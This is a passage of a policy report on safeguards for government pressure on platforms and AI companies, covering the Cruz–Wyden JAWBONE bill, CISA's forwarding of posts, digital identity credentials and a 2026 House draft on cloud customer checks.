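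Heim and colleagues argue that, besides measuring a customer's total computing power, cloud companies could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether the customer is training a model or running one. Checking finer points, such as what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. The researchers hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps the work private but can confirm facts about it, will eventually make these checks possible without that access.

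Identity checks can also reveal less. A government can issue a cryptographically signed digital credential. The holder's phone then proves one fact to a website, such as being over 18, and the website checks the signature and stores only the answer. Under EU law, member states must offer digital identity wallets with this feature by the end of 2026. Because the website never holds the identity document, it cannot leak it as happened at the chat service Discord, which said in October 2025 that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

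The credentials also have limits. People can lend their phones, and some people have neither a suitable phone nor official papers. In weaker designs, the issuer and the website can compare records and work out who the user was. Credentials work much better for yes-or-no questions than for bank-style customer checks. A cloud company needs a name to compare with a sanctions list, and one signed answer cannot describe the owners behind a shell company.

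### A public log of what officials ask for

CISA's emails to platforms stayed out of public view for over two years, partly because so many organisations handled the posts that no outsider could follow them. The obvious answer is to publish officials' requests. The U.S. Senate's *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act* (2026), a pending bill, would do this. As introduced by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, it covers broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers.

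At least every 120 days, federal agencies would have to submit to a central portal the messages they had sent these companies about people's expression or the companies' rules on it. A searchable public website would summarise each message and identify any request to remove or change content. Classified messages, messages about child abuse material and those that form part of a lawful investigation would be exempt, and officials could redact other sensitive details. The leaders of two congressional committees would see the full record every year. Companies could also use the website to complain of coercion, and each complaint would go to the agency's inspector general and to Congress within 15 days.

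These rules largely carry out three recommendations from the Senate Commerce Committee's investigation of CISA: openness about agencies' contacts, limits on officials, and a way for platforms to report pressure. The bill does not take up the committee's fourth recommendation, that before considering any new AI regulation, Congress should restrict federal AI programmes from curtailing speech.

The log would have exposed CISA's switchboarding better than any other safeguard. Reporters could have read in early 2021 that a federal agency was forwarding Americans' tweets, and critics could have argued about real examples. But with a 120-day interval, messages from September 2020 might not have appeared until after the election. The log would also omit reports that state election officials sent directly to companies, and probably those from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit with federal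 grants. After the Center took over the forwarding in 2022, the log could have been empty even though the reports continued.

The gap is larger for AI because the portal would record officials' requests to a company but not the company's reports to officials, so it would omit OpenAI's police referrals. Canada's proposal to make companies publish their referral criteria and figures comes closer to what AI monitoring needs.

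Harvard's Lumen database collects legal demands to take material down, but only those that companies choose to share. A recent case shows why requiring disclosure would help. In October 2025 the US attorney general demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting the movements of immigration officers, and Apple complied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the app's creator, has had to sue for the government's messages to Apple, Google and Meta. The EFF supports the aims of the Cruz–Wyden bill but warns that treating every official contact as coercion would discourage useful exchanges of information.

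### Telling people, and letting them sue

People cannot object to a report they don't know about. EU law requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post and to say, where relevant, whether the decision followed a notice from someone else. If American law had required the same, users whose tweets were restricted after CISA forwarded them would at least have known that an outsider had complained.

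Notice matters most when a company restricts an AI user's account or gives the user's data to someone else. Telling a million people a year that software had wrongly marked them as violent would frighten many of them for no benefit. Notice can also warn a real attacker. American wiretap law handles this risk by delaying notice. A judge ensures that the target is notified within 90 days after the surveillance order ends, and can postpone the notice for good cause. A chatbot company could likewise notify a user after the police had finished their inquiry, and the user could then appeal to have the file corrected.

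A right to sue goes further. The Cruz–Wyden bill would let people claim damages from federal agencies and officials who coerced or tried to coerce a company into suppressing lawful speech. Wyden argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that users cannot rely on companies to resist the government for them. The bill would ease the problems that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

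- A claim for damages does not depend on future harm.
- If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case for lack of standing, the plaintiff could request up to 30 days to gather evidence, with a possible 30 more.
- State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents.
- The government would have to prove that an exception applied.

Standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive, so Cruz went too far when he said, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), that the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech. Someone whose post stayed up would still have no case, and Hoft would still have had to show that Twitter acted because of a report.

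The bill would probably not have made CISA liable either. It defines coercion as taking, threatening or hinting at unfavourable action. Judges would consider, among other factors, whether the official had power over the company, whether the message included a disclaimer, and whether it led the company to break its own policies. CISA had little such power and used a disclaimer, and Twitter was applying its own rules. The right to sue is aimed at conduct like the White House's messages to Facebook in 2021.

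It also would not help most people harmed by AI monitoring. It would cover an official who threatened a company until it banned a critic from its chatbot or changed the chatbot's answers, but not a company that reported a user to the police. A law on AI monitoring would need its own right to sue over unlawful use or disclosure of chats, as wiretap law already has for intercepted calls.

Officials may become afraid to speak to companies at all. The bill reduces this risk by making the government pay any damages against an employee, except for wilful and wanton misconduct. Republican Eric Schmitt has proposed a separate bill that would remove platforms' legal protection for content decisions based on government messages, unless the messages served legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. A platform might then hesitate to delete a fake polling date if an official had pointed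 it out.

### End dates and auditors

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. CISA's managers never reached a point where they had to say what they had found, and a sunset clause would create one. Congress wrote an end date into the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous, and malicious" statements against the government. Courts convicted ten people under the act, including a member of Congress. It expired in 1801, so its opponents did not need the votes to repeal it.

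End dates can interrupt useful powers. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat data expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and companies lost its legal protection for about six weeks until Congress temporarily renewed it. An end date works better if the government must first publish the facts that would justify renewal. For an AI mandate, these might include the number of citizens reported, the share of reports that proved useful, and how often officials used the data for another purpose.

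Those figures are reliable only if someone checks them properly. The DHS Office of Inspector General dropped its request for CISA's contacts after a week and never tested the work against CISA's legal limits. An auditor of AI monitoring would need a deadline for companies and agencies to hand over records, and an instruction to test a random sample of reports against the legal limits. The Cruz–Wyden bill would do part of this by having inspectors general check every two years whether agencies were wrongly leaving messages out of the public log.

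Auditing also exposes private conversations to another stranger, so the sample should be small and the auditors should not keep copies. Auditors need protection from the people they audit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes such as Section 702, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

### The January 2026 House draft

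Egan and Heim's plan for customer checks had a threshold, a list of risk signs and regular reviews. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), a short draft bill by Democrat Josh Gottheimer dated 11 January, leaves out nearly all such details. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write regulations requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. If an "entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using the service, the company would send the verification to the intelligence agencies and CISA. Commerce, after consulting those agencies, would bar any such foreign customer that used the service for "malicious cyber-enabled activities". It would also report to Congress every year for five years and study, with CISA, whether companies could screen out malicious customers in advance.

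The draft takes its definition of a specified foreign entity from a 2025 tax provision meant to keep companies tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from claiming energy tax credits. It also covers citizens of those countries who are not American citizens or permanent residents. A Chinese student in Boston who rented a server for her coursework would probably count as a specified foreign entity.

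| Safeguard | What the draft has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in statute | AI training, but only in the titles | Any mention of AI training in the duties themselves |
| Targets defined by conduct | Bans depend on malicious activity | Reports depend on who the customer is, not what it does |
| Purpose limitation and retention | Nothing | Limits on use by intelligence agencies, and a date for deletion |
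| Test before searching citizens' data | Nothing | Protection for Americans named in the files |
| Collecting less | Identity checks only, no content | A computing threshold and a rule against storing documents |
| Public log | Annual figures for Congress | Publication, and a record of agencies' requests |
| Notice and appeal | Nothing | Both |
| Sunset clause | Reports end after five years | An end to the duty itself |
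| Independent audit | Commerce reports on its own work | Outside auditors with access to files |
| Right to sue | Nothing | A remedy for customers wrongly barred |

The first row has the most serious gap. The draft's titles refer to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres, but the duties apply to any use of rented computing, including a personal website. A regulator who followed the text would build a much larger system than the titles suggest. The draft also does not define the word "associated". The duty to verify covers only foreign customers, but Commerce could read the duty to report as reaching an American start-up with a Chinese investor.

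The draft does better on speech because it doesn't require anyone to judge opinions and gives cloud companies no reason to read customers' files. Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. A computing threshold, a definition of association, a deletion date, an appeal and an end date would each take a sentence or two. The protections for Americans' data would take more work, because the intelligence agencies have their own rules on what they may keep and share.

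The draft has no bill number, and Congress does not appear to have taken it up in this form. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill he introduced that summer with Republican John Moolenaar would instead let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. In the same statement, Moolenaar described the bill as requiring companies to verify their users, which fits the January draft better. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also combined the two descriptions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9546 as a bill on "exceptions for notifications" to the government, which matches the voluntary version. The House referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

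The voluntary bill avoids most of the compelled-search problem because companies would choose whether to look and whether to report. But it could expose more about customers than the compulsory January draft, which required only proof of identity. Current law generally forbids cloud companies to give customers' content or records to the government. The new bill would add exceptions, and the official record refers to the parts of that law on both content and records, so a company might be allowed to hand over a customer's files. The voluntary bill therefore needs limits on use and rules for deletion at least as much as the January draft does.

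The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, a day after the date on Gottheimer's draft, is separate from both bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export, with licences and penalties. Cloud companies would have to learn more about their customers to comply, but the duty would depend on the chips and the destination.

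### Would tight limits blind the defenders?

Security officials can object that every rule protecting Americans also protects foreigners who pose as Americans. The Russian research centre that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 employed sincere local researchers, and an agency barred from looking at sincere people might never have found the operators behind them. This is a good argument against forbidding any contact with citizens' data, but a weaker one against limiting what agencies do with that data afterwards. An investigator could follow a Russian account to the people it had fooled and still be forbidden to report their opinions or keep their names.

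Short retention periods create a similar difficulty. Companies sometimes connect a new operation to one they stopped a year earlier, which they can do only if they kept records of it. They could keep records of banned accounts for years but delete dismissed flags within weeks, since the two kinds of record concern very different people.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the Cruz–Wyden bill when the committee debated it on 16 September 2026. The bill exempts actions taken under federal law, but Congress has set no federal standards for AI, so she argued that the bill could apply to ordinary safety requests. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She called this a "content action with no existing federal law behind it", for which the employee could be sued.

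Cantwell's example is weaker than it sounds, because the bill forbids coercion and a simple request carries no threat. Her point is stronger if the request fails and an official warns the company that it might lose government contracts. The official would be taking a real legal risk if the model's answer counted as protected speech, as a textbook explanation might. The committee increased that risk by limiting the exemption to federal law, since the original text also covered state law. The public log is also a problem because it would cover requests as well as threats. Readers could learn from an entry which model explains enrichment, unless officials redacted it.

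Her amendment would have removed the log and the references to AI providers, and would have allowed consent decrees under the act only if judges found them to be in the public interest. The committee rejected it 15–13 and approved the bill 18–10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. The Cato Institute supports the bill, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

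Congress could meet most of Cantwell's objection by passing a narrow law on dangerous AI capabilities. The Energy Department employee would then have a statute to cite, and the employee's successors could see where their authority ended.
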